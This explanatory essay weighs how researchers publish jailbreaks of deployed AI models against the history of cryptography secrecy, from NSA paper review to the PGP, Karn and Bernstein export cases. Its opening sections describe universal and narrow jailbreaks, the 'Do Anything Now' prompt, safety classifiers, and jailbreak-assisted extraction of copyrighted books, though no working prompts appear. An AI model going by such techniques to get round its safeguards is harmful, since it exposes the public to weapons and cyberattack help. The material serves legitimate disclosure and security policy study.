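# Publishing attacks on deployed AI models: lessons from the fights over cryptography and exploit research

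## What counts as an attack on an AI model, and the ways to publish one

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output its developer meant to block. People outside the AI companies find jailbreaks regularly, and whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Cryptographers and software security researchers faced the same decision earlier. From the 1970s on, governments and companies tried to stop some of them from publishing ciphers and software flaws, and later dropped most of those restrictions.

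Suppose a researcher working alone writes a prompt that makes a chatbot with millions of users answer almost anything its developer trained it to refuse, including questions about chemical weapons and breaking into computer networks. If the researcher says nothing, the developer may never learn of the problem, and someone less scrupulous may find the same prompt. If the researcher posts it, every reader can use it until the developer blocks it. A private report avoids both outcomes if the developer answers. But the developer may ask the researcher never to disclose the prompt, and the same prompt may work on three other companies' models.

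### The model and its safeguards

The chatbot is a deployed model, meaning one that outside users can already use. Most leading models run on servers under the developer's control. The model itself consists of billions of numbers, its weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. When users reach a model over the internet, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out, the weights never leave those servers. Users send text and get text back. (Some developers do release their weights. Whoever downloads such a model can strip out its safeguards, so jailbreaks matter less there.)

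Developers protect a model with layers of safeguards. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those that look harmful. They also monitor accounts for patterns of misuse and limit who gets access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the security term "defense in depth" for this arrangement in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). No layer is perfect, but an attacker has to beat several. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners, had fewer. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 would have mattered because the safeguards were what separated the public from the partners' version.

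When Anthropic put its first generation of classifiers around a model, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. But classifiers also block harmless requests. For Fable 5, the company set them to block many requests that were probably benign, as a safety margin. A prompt can therefore get past a safeguard without obtaining anything dangerous.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of prohibited requests, while a narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses "Do Anything Now" as its example of an early universal jailbreak. It was a block of text that people could attach to almost any request to the first ChatGPT, whether about hacking, weapons or sex. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* likens a universal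 jailbreak to a recipe that a user can rely on throughout a harmful project requiring many exchanges with the model. Building a weapon or attacking a network takes many steps, and a narrow jailbreak may help with only one of them.

How hard it is to find a universal jailbreak depends heavily on the model. In July 2026 the safety organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed by more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. This puts a lower bound on the cost but doesn't prove that the models are safe. Days later Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cited a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to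 help with cyberattacks. The researcher in the opening case is realistic, since the UK's AI Security Institute had needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

The danger of a jailbreak depends on both its breadth and its uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model beyond what other available tools already allow. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell before anyone else could would have given attackers a great deal of uplift, but one that finds it today gives them none, because every scanner already detects it.

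Companies and outsiders also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 answering questions about explosives, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with what the hacker said were the model's internal instructions. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the safety systems, since a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. That argument has some merit, given how wide the safety margin was. But the company was judging a test of its own product, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers in that position have an incentive to understate what people find.

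### Attacks that extract data or parameters

The US standards agency NIST sorts attacks on generative AI into evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse, and jailbreaks are a means of misuse. Two kinds of privacy attack are easy to confuse with jailbreaks. In data reconstruction, as NIST (2025) defines it, an attacker with access to a trained model recovers private records or other sensitive material from its training data. In model extraction, the attacker sends the model many queries to learn its architecture or parameters (weights).

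Researchers sometimes use a jailbreak to extract training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of well-known books, asked them to continue, and measured how much of each book they reproduced nearly word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the team jailbroke them. Claude then reproduced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after a chapter, at 4.0%. The models reproduced far less of most other books the team tried.

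A decision about whether to publish an attack should consider who could be hurt. A paper on extracting books from a model can expose the developer to copyright claims, and one on extracting parameters can reveal its trade secrets. If the training data included private records, extracting them also harms the people they describe. A jailbreak that gets a model to answer weapons questions endangers people who have no dealings with the developer. So a company that asks researchers to keep quiet about an extraction attack is largely protecting itself, while a similar request about a dangerous jailbreak may also protect the public, even if the company's reputation is at stake too.

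### Six levels of detail

"Publishing a jailbreak" can mean anything from one sentence to a full set of weapons instructions. The levels below are ordered from least detail to most and use the opening case as an example.

| What the researcher publishes | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| That a flaw exists: "this chatbot has a universal jailbreak" | Customers and officials learn not to lean on the safeguards; attackers learn that a search is worthwhile |
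| Its general class, such as a weakness in how the classifiers screen requests | Other developers can check their own models; skilled attackers know where to look |
| The method, explained as in a research paper | Researchers can reproduce and test it; skilled attackers can rebuild it |
| Code that carries out the method | Anyone able to run the program can produce new prompts |
| Working prompts | Anyone can paste them in until the developer blocks them |
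| Harmful outputs, such as the chatbot's answers about weapons | Readers have the dangerous information without needing the model |

Code and working prompts are the equivalent of an exploit in software security, which is code or a procedure that makes practical use of a flaw. The table ranks the levels by how little work remains for the reader, which is not quite the same as how long the damage lasts. Once the developer retrains a classifier to catch a prompt, that prompt no longer works on that model. The code may keep producing new prompts, though, and fixing the chatbot cannot undo the release of weapons instructions.

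Ahmed and colleagues made such a choice, publishing their method and measurements but releasing full-length outputs only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright. For dangerous jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work at a high level once the developer has had time to fix the flaw, but would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. CNAS makes a similar distinction when it rates how far a jailbreak has spread, treating an openly published prompt as a step beyond an openly published technique. On Anthropic's draft scale, publication itself makes a jailbreak more severe. A technique already public gets the top score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

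The distinction between a method and a prompt matters less for weakly defended models, because withholding one prompt does little to stop an attacker who can build another from published techniques. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models just by combining simple techniques that were already public.

### Embargo, coordinated disclosure, withholding and open release

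An embargo is a period of silence between reporting a flaw and publishing it, with an agreed end date. In the opening case, the researcher would tell the chatbot's developer, agree on a date perhaps three months away, and say nothing in public until then.

An embargo is usually part of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. For a universal jailbreak, the finder may need to tell several companies, since the same prompt may work on all their models. Ahmed and colleagues notified four developers in September 2025 and published after 90 days, a waiting period taken from software security. Their attack still worked on some of the systems when the period ended. Under coordinated disclosure, that is no reason to delay publication, because a deadline that moves whenever a company is slow puts no pressure on the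 company.

Withholding means keeping a finding, or its working details, unpublished with no end date. The researcher might withhold the prompt because it seems too dangerous ever to release, or because they signed a confidentiality agreement, which some companies' reward programmes require. The argument for withholding weakens as rediscovery becomes more likely. Rediscovery means someone else independently finding a flaw that its first finder has kept private. If ten other people are likely to find the same prompt this year, keeping it private gives little protection, and the chatbot's customers go on trusting safeguards that do not work.

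Open release means publishing a working method at once, without waiting for a fix. Software security researchers call this full disclosure. The researcher would post the jailbreak on X that afternoon, and the developer would learn of it along with everyone else. This puts great pressure on the developer and gives attackers a head start. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe for a powerful jailbreak, but say many jailbreakers prefer it to signing an agreement that may silence them indefinitely.

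A researcher can mix these options without being inconsistent. For example, they could announce on the first day that the jailbreak exists, publish the method after a fix, and never release the prompt or the answers about weapons.

Researchers face a legal risk even before they choose when to publish. Probing a model for harmful outputs breaks most developers' terms of use, so a person who reports a jailbreak also admits to a breach. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. Without one, a researcher may decide it is safest to say nothing, even if a report would benefit the public.

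### Prior restraint and export control

A prior restraint is a legal order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication. Punishment afterwards, such as damages for breaking a contract, leaves the public able to read the material. American courts distrust prior restraint because of the English licensing system, which expired in 1695. Under that system, nobody could print anything without approval from the state or the church, as Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* recounts. The US Supreme Court applies a "heavy presumption" that any prior restraint is unconstitutional. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in that case that publication would have to "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Federal courts have used this test since, according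 to First Amendment Watch, and it is very hard to meet. A court order forbidding the researcher to post the jailbreak would have to overcome the same presumption, whether the government or the developer asked for it. The government would probably have a better chance of blocking instructions for a chemical weapon than a general account of the method. A confidentiality agreement that the researcher signed freely is different because the researcher consented to the restriction.

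An export control is a rule requiring a government licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners, including, in some cases, foreigners inside the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which is called a deemed export. An engineer in California could therefore need a licence to show a controlled design to a foreign colleague. The Commerce Department, which runs this system, can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by confidential letter, with immediate effect. Software already in wide circulation generally falls outside the rules. An export control works as a prior restraint when it applies to text or source code that someone wants to publish, because the author has to get permission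 first.

### Why people compare AI with cryptography

Cryptography went through both kinds of restriction. Until the 1970s, knowledge of it in the United States was largely confined to the National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking and code-making service, and export control was one way of limiting its spread, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Like AI models, ciphers had ordinary commercial uses, but governments worried about enemies using them. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after reports of a jailbreak, the comparison with cryptography came up at once. EFF, a digital rights group that had fought the encryption controls in court in the 1990s, responded by citing the principle from those cases that "code is speech". Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models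 like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods.

But the comparison covers two kinds of restriction. A government or company can restrict knowledge of an attack, for instance with a court order against a conference talk, a confidentiality agreement or a rule that makes research secret. It can also restrict access to the system attacked, by checking users' identities, admitting only chosen partners or shutting the model off. In the opening case, the authorities could silence the researcher or take the chatbot offline until the developer fixes it. The June 2026 order restricted access to the model.

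Restricting information about an encryption program is nearly the same as restricting access to it, because anyone who has the source code has a working copy of the product. The two are separate for a model on a company's servers. Someone can have the complete text of a jailbreak without access to the model, and even a user with full access never sees the weights or the source code. The history of the fights over cryptography therefore applies more directly to attempts to keep a jailbreak secret than to controls on access, since a jailbreak is text that people can copy and pass on like a published algorithm.

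Lawyers disagree about how closely the cryptography precedents fit AI models. EFF grants that AI models raise new questions but holds that limits on access raise the same free speech concerns. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that making AI research secret by law would be a classic prior restraint, and that restricting access to a model over the internet would be an administrative prior restraint. They also think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. Rozenshtein questions whether using a model remotely is an export at all, since export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software.

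The two measures also harm different people. An order against publishing the jailbreak silences one researcher and keeps the finding from others who might have learned from it. Shutting off the chatbot takes it away from millions of people who never tried to jailbreak it. The developer can switch the chatbot back on after a fix, but nobody can recall a prompt that thousands of people have already copied.

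## The NSA asks cryptographers to submit papers for review, 1977–1989

In 1976 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineering professor at Stanford, and his student Whitfield Diffie published "New Directions in Cryptography". Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Diffie and Hellman proposed giving each person two related keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. This method, called public-key cryptography, lets strangers communicate securely over a computer network. In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA, a practical version developed by three MIT researchers. Some 7,000 people wrote in to request the technical report, according to a history in Stanford's magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs 2014).

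The National Security Agency (NSA) thought open research threatened both its codebreaking and its code-making. It regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified, though it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material. But it had no legal authority over their work. In April 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, that a presidential directive gave them control over all cryptographic work. NSF's lawyers had already looked for such a directive and found none that covered research. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the officials then said they would have to get a law passed.

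### Meyer's letter to the IEEE

In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell with more of them. Meyer argued that cryptography papers fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for weapons, and that the IEEE and its authors might face prosecution. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee later reached the same conclusion.

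Hellman took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz. In a memo, Hellman granted that secrecy about cryptography had greatly helped the Allies in the Second World War, but he argued that businesses now needed encryption too and that leaving them without it also threatened national security. He had also asked NSA staff which topics to avoid, and they had refused to tell him. Schwartz concluded that publishing was legal, but he warned Hellman informally that although Stanford would defend him in court, it could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

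Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at Cornell. Schwartz advised against it because they were not Stanford employees and a long court case would be harder on a doctoral student than on a professor. Hellman also had tenure (Monteiro, 2026, *Security Is Not Enough*). The students still wanted to speak, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On October 10, 1977, they stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks.

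The government took no action against anyone. The audience heard all the Stanford papers despite Meyer's letter, but the letter kept two students from presenting their own work. A legal threat can deter people even when its basis is doubtful, especially people without an institution obliged to defend them.

### Secrecy orders on two inventions

The NSA did have legal power over inventors who applied for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must order an invention kept secret if the head of a defence agency believes disclosing it would harm national security.

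George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for a cipher device on April 21, 1978. Disclosing how the device worked could bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason, end date or method of appeal. It also required Davida to name everyone who had received his technical report, which his department might already have sent to anyone who asked for it. Newspapers across the country covered the story, and the Patent Office withdrew the order on June 15.

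At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and his co-inventors received a secrecy order on their cheap voice scrambler, which would let people talk by telephone or radio without being overheard. Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978, and the inventors got their patent in February 1980.

Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became NSA director in the summer of 1977, explained the two orders differently. He called Davida's a bureaucratic error that middle managers had approved even though the material was already in the open literature. After that, senior staff had to review such requests. They disagreed about the Nicolai application, and Inman himself decided to ask for secrecy because he thought the agency should err on the side of national security. The Nicolai order is therefore better evidence of how the NSA weighed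 a doubtful case. It lasted about six months, and Inman later complained that the order had been good publicity for the scrambler.

Orders like these were rare. In the 1979 fiscal year the Patent Office received 107,409 applications and issued 243 secrecy orders, only 43 of them on applications that had arrived without classification markings. By 1980 the NSA had seven orders in force, six of which covered inventions from the 1930s. But the House Committee on Government Operations found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Inman said that Davida would not have faced an order if he had gone to an academic journal instead of the Patent Office. An inventor who wanted to avoid an order therefore had a reason to publish first, which the NSA wanted to prevent.

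### The Justice Department's opinion

While Davida's order was still in force, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel privately told the White House that the export rules Meyer had cited were partly unconstitutional. Its memo of May 11, 1978, to President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, was titled *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*. The rules required private scientists and mathematicians to get a licence before disclosing cryptographic ideas they had developed without government support. The office's lawyers concluded that this was a prior restraint and that the rules lacked the safeguards that might justify one. But they thought a requirement to submit papers before publication might be lawful if it came with precise guidelines and procedural protections.

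Neither the Justice Department nor Press published the opinion. Until a House subcommittee released it in 1980, researchers went on working under rules that the government's own lawyers thought invalid. Inman told the subcommittee that he disagreed with the opinion and that it did not bind the NSA. He said that one hires lawyers to support positions one has already taken. He was reassured by a 1978 appeals court decision that had upheld the ITAR in a case about rocket and missile data. The Justice Department replied that blueprints for military equipment were different from cryptographic ideas, and that the decision did not settle whether the government could restrict those ideas.

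The State Department, which ran the ITAR, clarified in February 1980 that authors did not need approval to publish in the United States but did need it before disclosing technical data to foreigners at a conference. The department still counted algorithms with an "advanced cryptologic application" as technical data. Since cryptography conferences drew foreign researchers, this left much uncertainty, which remained when Daniel Bernstein sued over the export rules in the 1990s.

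### Inman's case for restraint

In October 1978, Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director. He made his argument at more length in a speech in January 1979. The NSA would not intercept messages, he said, if it did not sometimes break foreign codes. If American academics found and published the weaknesses it exploited, foreign governments would switch to better ciphers. He added that academics might also independently discover principles that the NSA used in its own equipment, and that publishing those could help someone attack American communications.

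The second danger was serious partly because cipher machines stay in service for decades, so the NSA could not simply replace them all when a damaging paper came out. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reported that some American equipment then in use dated from shortly after the Second World War, and that the agency was designing systems to last until 2030.

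Inman did not want to stop outside research, which he thought could also benefit the government. He thought any limit on publishing inside the United States should apply only to a core of information likely to do discernible harm. He wanted the government to carry the burden of proof, get a court's approval, and compensate anyone who lost money. These conditions were stricter than anything in the Invention Secrecy Act. He was much more willing to control exports of equipment and the technical data directly related to it.

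Inman told Congress in March 1980 that publication had cost the country vital intelligence in documented cases, but that he could not describe them in an open hearing. He suggested that the subcommittee ask the House intelligence committee for its conclusions. He also said that none of the ideas outsiders had published so far were new to the government, which had usually examined them some years earlier. The NSA worried about how far the same researchers might get in ten years. This worry is coherent, but it also weakens the case for restraint, because if outsiders kept reaching the government's ideas within a few years, silencing particular authors would gain the government only a little time.

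Davida, who testified beside Inman, objected that nobody could separate cryptographic theory from its applications. A programmer with a microprocessor could turn a published procedure into a working cipher almost overnight, so restricting the applications would mean restricting mathematics. Inman agreed that policing ideas would be extraordinarily difficult, and said it could work only if the researchers consented.

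Decades later, Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage was smaller than he had feared. Strong ciphers became available, but few people outside governments wanted them, so less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had projected. Inman had seen intelligence that outsiders had not, so his judgement counts for a lot. He added that if he were deciding again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could supply encryption to protect companies' secrets, and he cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter.

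### The voluntary review scheme

Inman first tried to get a law that would restrict cryptographic research much as the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons, which is secret from the moment anyone produces it. The bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's internal history, so Inman had to rely on persuasion.

The American Council on Education, which represents universities, used NSF money to set up a Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, along with Davida and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. Schwartz asked the others to take it on faith that publishing could endanger national security, because he could not show them the proof. They provisionally agreed, and in May they voted 7–1 to consider a system of prior restraint. Cipher Deavours,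 an editor of the journal *Cryptologia* who sat in on the May meeting, complained that few of the members knew any cryptology.

The group turned down compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary trial instead. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return each manuscript promptly and explain, as far as secrecy allowed, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors who took part could still ignore the result.

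Davida alone dissented. He argued, in Wallerstein's summary, that basic research could not be separated from knowledge useful for real systems, that a voluntary scheme might be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as support for controls. No compulsory scheme followed, but an episode from NSF's grant programme supports his first argument. The NSA had reviewed and approved an application by Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, for the grant that funded the work on RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the application was worded so generally that the reviewers missed the threat.

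By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two. Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction but gives no details of any changes. The field then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. MIT already routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as it sent them to other experts for comment. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93% of the papers it received.

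These figures show that the NSA objected to little of what it saw, but not that the scheme prevented harm, because authors with the most sensitive results could choose not to submit them. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through this way, and it also disliked reviewing manuscripts that journals were already circulating to referees.

The agency had more leverage through research funding. In August 1980 NSF told Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, that it would not fund parts of his research proposal because the NSA wanted to fund them instead. Adleman refused the NSA's money, fearing that the agency would classify his results. NSF gave him the grant that December, on condition that he hold back any potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the same wording for Rivest and negotiated a different version.

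Voluntary review lasted about a decade. Inman said it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied. It relied on courtesy among a few dozen colleagues, and was never likely to last once companies and programmers with no obligation to the NSA entered the field.

### The Xerox paper

By 1989, Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood silently on the stage at Cornell, was working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. He had written a paper on encrypting data quickly in software, without the special hardware that most systems needed. Xerox showed the paper to the government while applying for an export licence for a program. Company executives told the *New York Times* that NSA officials had said they would prefer that the paper not be published. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that the NSA said it had no record of a review.

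Xerox decided not to publish. One of Merkle's reviewers passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, who posted it on July 13, 1989, to Usenet, a network of discussion groups. The post reached more than 8,000 sites worldwide. In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) claimed that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. The company denied that NSA pressure had influenced its decision. Gilmore also argued that the posting was legal because the work was neither classified nor government-funded, Xerox had handed out copies for months without conditions, and the export rules exempted published material. To make sure the paper counted as published, he offered copies to anyone who sent him $10.

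Nobody prosecuted or sued Gilmore. If he was right about the threat, Xerox stayed silent to avoid losing a customer, and the NSA couldn't use that threat against an outsider who had a copy. But Gilmore had also overruled Merkle, the author. He said Merkle wanted the work released, but Merkle sent the sites a short letter disagreeing with what Gilmore had done.

### How long the secrets lasted

Two discoveries that governments kept to themselves later turned up in the open, so it is possible to measure how long secrecy held. They cannot give a general rate, because nobody outside can count the secrets that never came out. (Researchers have since tried to measure rediscovery for software flaws, where there are many more cases.)

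| Discovery | Found in secret | Found in public | Secret work acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | 1990 | 1994 |
| The idea of public-key cryptography | Britain, 1970 | 1976 | 1997 |
| A method equivalent to RSA | Britain, 1973 | 1977 | 1997 |
| A method equivalent to Diffie-Hellman key exchange | Britain, 1974 | 1976 | 1997 |

Differential cryptanalysis is a way to attack ciphers by encrypting pairs of messages with chosen differences and studying how the results differ. IBM's researchers found it while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. They chose the cipher's S-boxes, the lookup tables that scramble the data, to resist the attack. The NSA already knew of it and asked IBM to keep the design principles private. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published the attack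 in 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed that IBM had known about the attack and kept it secret to preserve an American advantage.

The technique therefore stayed secret for about 16 years. The NSA could use it against foreign ciphers, and DES protected its users against an attack they had never heard of. But the secrecy hurt other cipher designers. In a 1989 paper, for example, Merkle complained that the reasons behind the DES tables were secret and proposed his own designs, including the cipher Khafre and Snefru, a function for detecting altered files. Biham and Shamir soon used differential cryptanalysis to break versions of both.

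Secrecy about the design principles also damaged trust in DES, because outsiders could not tell which changes had made the cipher safer. Its tables were unusually strong, but critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. The NSA did weaken DES by pressing IBM to shorten its key. The agency wanted 48 bits instead of 64, and the two settled on 56.

The British secret did not last nearly as long. James Ellis, at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. Academics in California and Massachusetts had independently made the same discoveries by 1977. The most likely reason for the difference is that computer networks had created a need for public-key methods and people outside government were looking for them, whereas few academics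 in the 1970s were trying to break modern ciphers.

The British secrecy seems to have benefited no one. GCHQ made little use of the discovery at the time, and after 1977 foreign governments could read about the same methods in a library. MIT got the American patent on RSA. GCHQ acknowledged its researchers' work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

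## Encryption export licences and the lawsuits against them, 1991–2000

The papers that the NSA reviewed in the 1980s described ciphers that a reader still had to build. An encryption program is a working cipher, and by 1991 anyone with a computer and a modem could send one abroad in minutes. The US government relied on export licences to prevent this. McClure writes in *First Amendment Freedoms and the Encryption Export Battle* that Americans could make, sell and use encryption of any strength at home but needed permission to export the stronger kinds.

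### What an exporter had to do

The Arms Export Control Act let the president designate goods as munitions, and the State Department kept the list. It included tanks, radar, body armour and cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". Cash machines and some mass-market programs were exempt. An author who was unsure about a program had to ask the State Department, which consulted other departments before answering. If the program was on the list, the author had to register as an arms dealer and then apply for a licence. Cohn, a lawyer who fought the rules in court, complained about these requirements in a 1996 filing.

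Monteiro writes that, in practice, the government did not allow exports of systems with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the government's own 56-bit DES cipher had 65,536 times as many possible keys as a 40-bit cipher.

The rules exempted published "technical data", meaning information about weapons, and Gilmore had relied on that exemption when he posted Merkle's paper in 1989. But the exemption did not cover encryption software, which the State Department classed as a weapon itself, so a program that anyone could buy in a shop or copy from a library might still need a licence.

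### Zimmermann and PGP

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It used public-key cryptography and 128-bit keys. Someone posted it on the internet, and it soon spread around the world. Zimmermann said other people had posted it, and his lawyer, Philip Dubois, said Zimmermann had only given it to friends.

Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*. They wanted to know whether he had posted the program himself and whether posting it was a crime. Arthur, in the *Independent*, put the maximum sentence for unlicensed export at 51 months in prison. In January 1996 the prosecutors closed the case without charging Zimmermann or explaining why. One of them, William Keane, told the *Wall Street Journal*, "I caution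 people against concluding the Internet is now free for export," a remark that McCullagh (1996) passed on to a mailing list.

The investigation did nothing to contain PGP, which people abroad already had. It also did not settle whether putting a program on an American computer that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it, the question that mattered most to other programmers. Keane insisted that the law had not changed, so anyone who did what Zimmermann had done still risked years under investigation.

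### Karn's book and disk

Philip Karn, a network engineer in San Diego, set out to show that the rules made no sense. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included complete printed source code (the program text that programmers write and read) for several strong ciphers. The department answered within three weeks that it did not control the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same source code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition. He lost two appeals within the department, the second in June 1995.

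The government's lawyers argued that code on a disk gives its owner an easier and more reliable way to encrypt than a printed listing. Typing in many pages of code does take time and introduce errors, but a foreign intelligence service could hire people to do it. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed books of PGP's source code, which had left the United States legally, and rebuilt the program from them.

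Karn sued and lost in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the executive put on the munitions list. He could still hear Karn's constitutional claims, but he rejected them too. He treated the rule as independent of what the code expressed, so he applied a lenient test from a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card. He also called the dispute a "political question" for the president and Congress.

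In January 1997 the appeals court sent Karn's case back because the government had just rewritten its rules. Seven months later the Commerce Department, which had taken over the licensing, classified the disk as a controlled "encryption item". The case was still open when the government relaxed the rules in 2000, and Karn then agreed to let the court dismiss it. Karn wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted", though he would have liked to win in court.

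### Bernstein asks whether he can publish

Daniel Bernstein ran into the export rules in 1992 as a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. The rules restricted encryption programs but not hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd, because anyone could easily build a cipher out of a hash function. To prove it, he wrote Snuffle, a program that turned a hash function into a cipher. The source code took up less than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so Snuffle could not encrypt anything until one was added.

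In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department about the two parts of Snuffle, one for encrypting and one for decrypting, and about an academic paper describing them. Officials replied in August that Snuffle was a munition but did not make clear whether they also meant the paper, as Judge Marilyn Hall Patel recounted in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996). They added that a finished commercial product containing Snuffle might not need the department's permission. Bernstein asked again in July 1993, listing five items separately. In October the department told him all five were munitions, including the paper and two sets of instructions in plain English.

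He sued in February 1995. That June the department wrote that its rulings had covered only the two programs and that it did not control the paper. It had taken the student three years and a lawsuit to find out that he could publish his own paper. The government never claimed that the paper was dangerous, but its officials had failed to say what they were restricting, so a researcher who wanted to stay within the law had to assume that publishing was prohibited.

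Patel, the federal district judge in San Francisco who heard the case, ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she became the first judge to hold that source code is speech under the First Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. That December she held that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint.

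By then President Clinton had ordered that control of non-military encryption move from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The new rules came out three weeks after Patel's ruling and in some ways were stricter than Commerce's rules for other software. Posting encryption source code on the internet now counted as exporting it unless the author took steps to keep foreigners out. Commerce normally exempted software that was already public or came from basic research, but not encryption software. Clinton's order said the government was controlling such software because of what it could do, not because of any information it conveyed, which was plainly an attempt to get around the First Amendment.

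Bernstein added the Commerce Department to his lawsuit, and in August 1997 Patel struck down the new rules too. She wrote that the exemption for printed code "makes little or no sense and is untenable", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*. She also barred the government from enforcing the rules against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. The order never took effect, because she and the appeals court suspended it while the government appealed.

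### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

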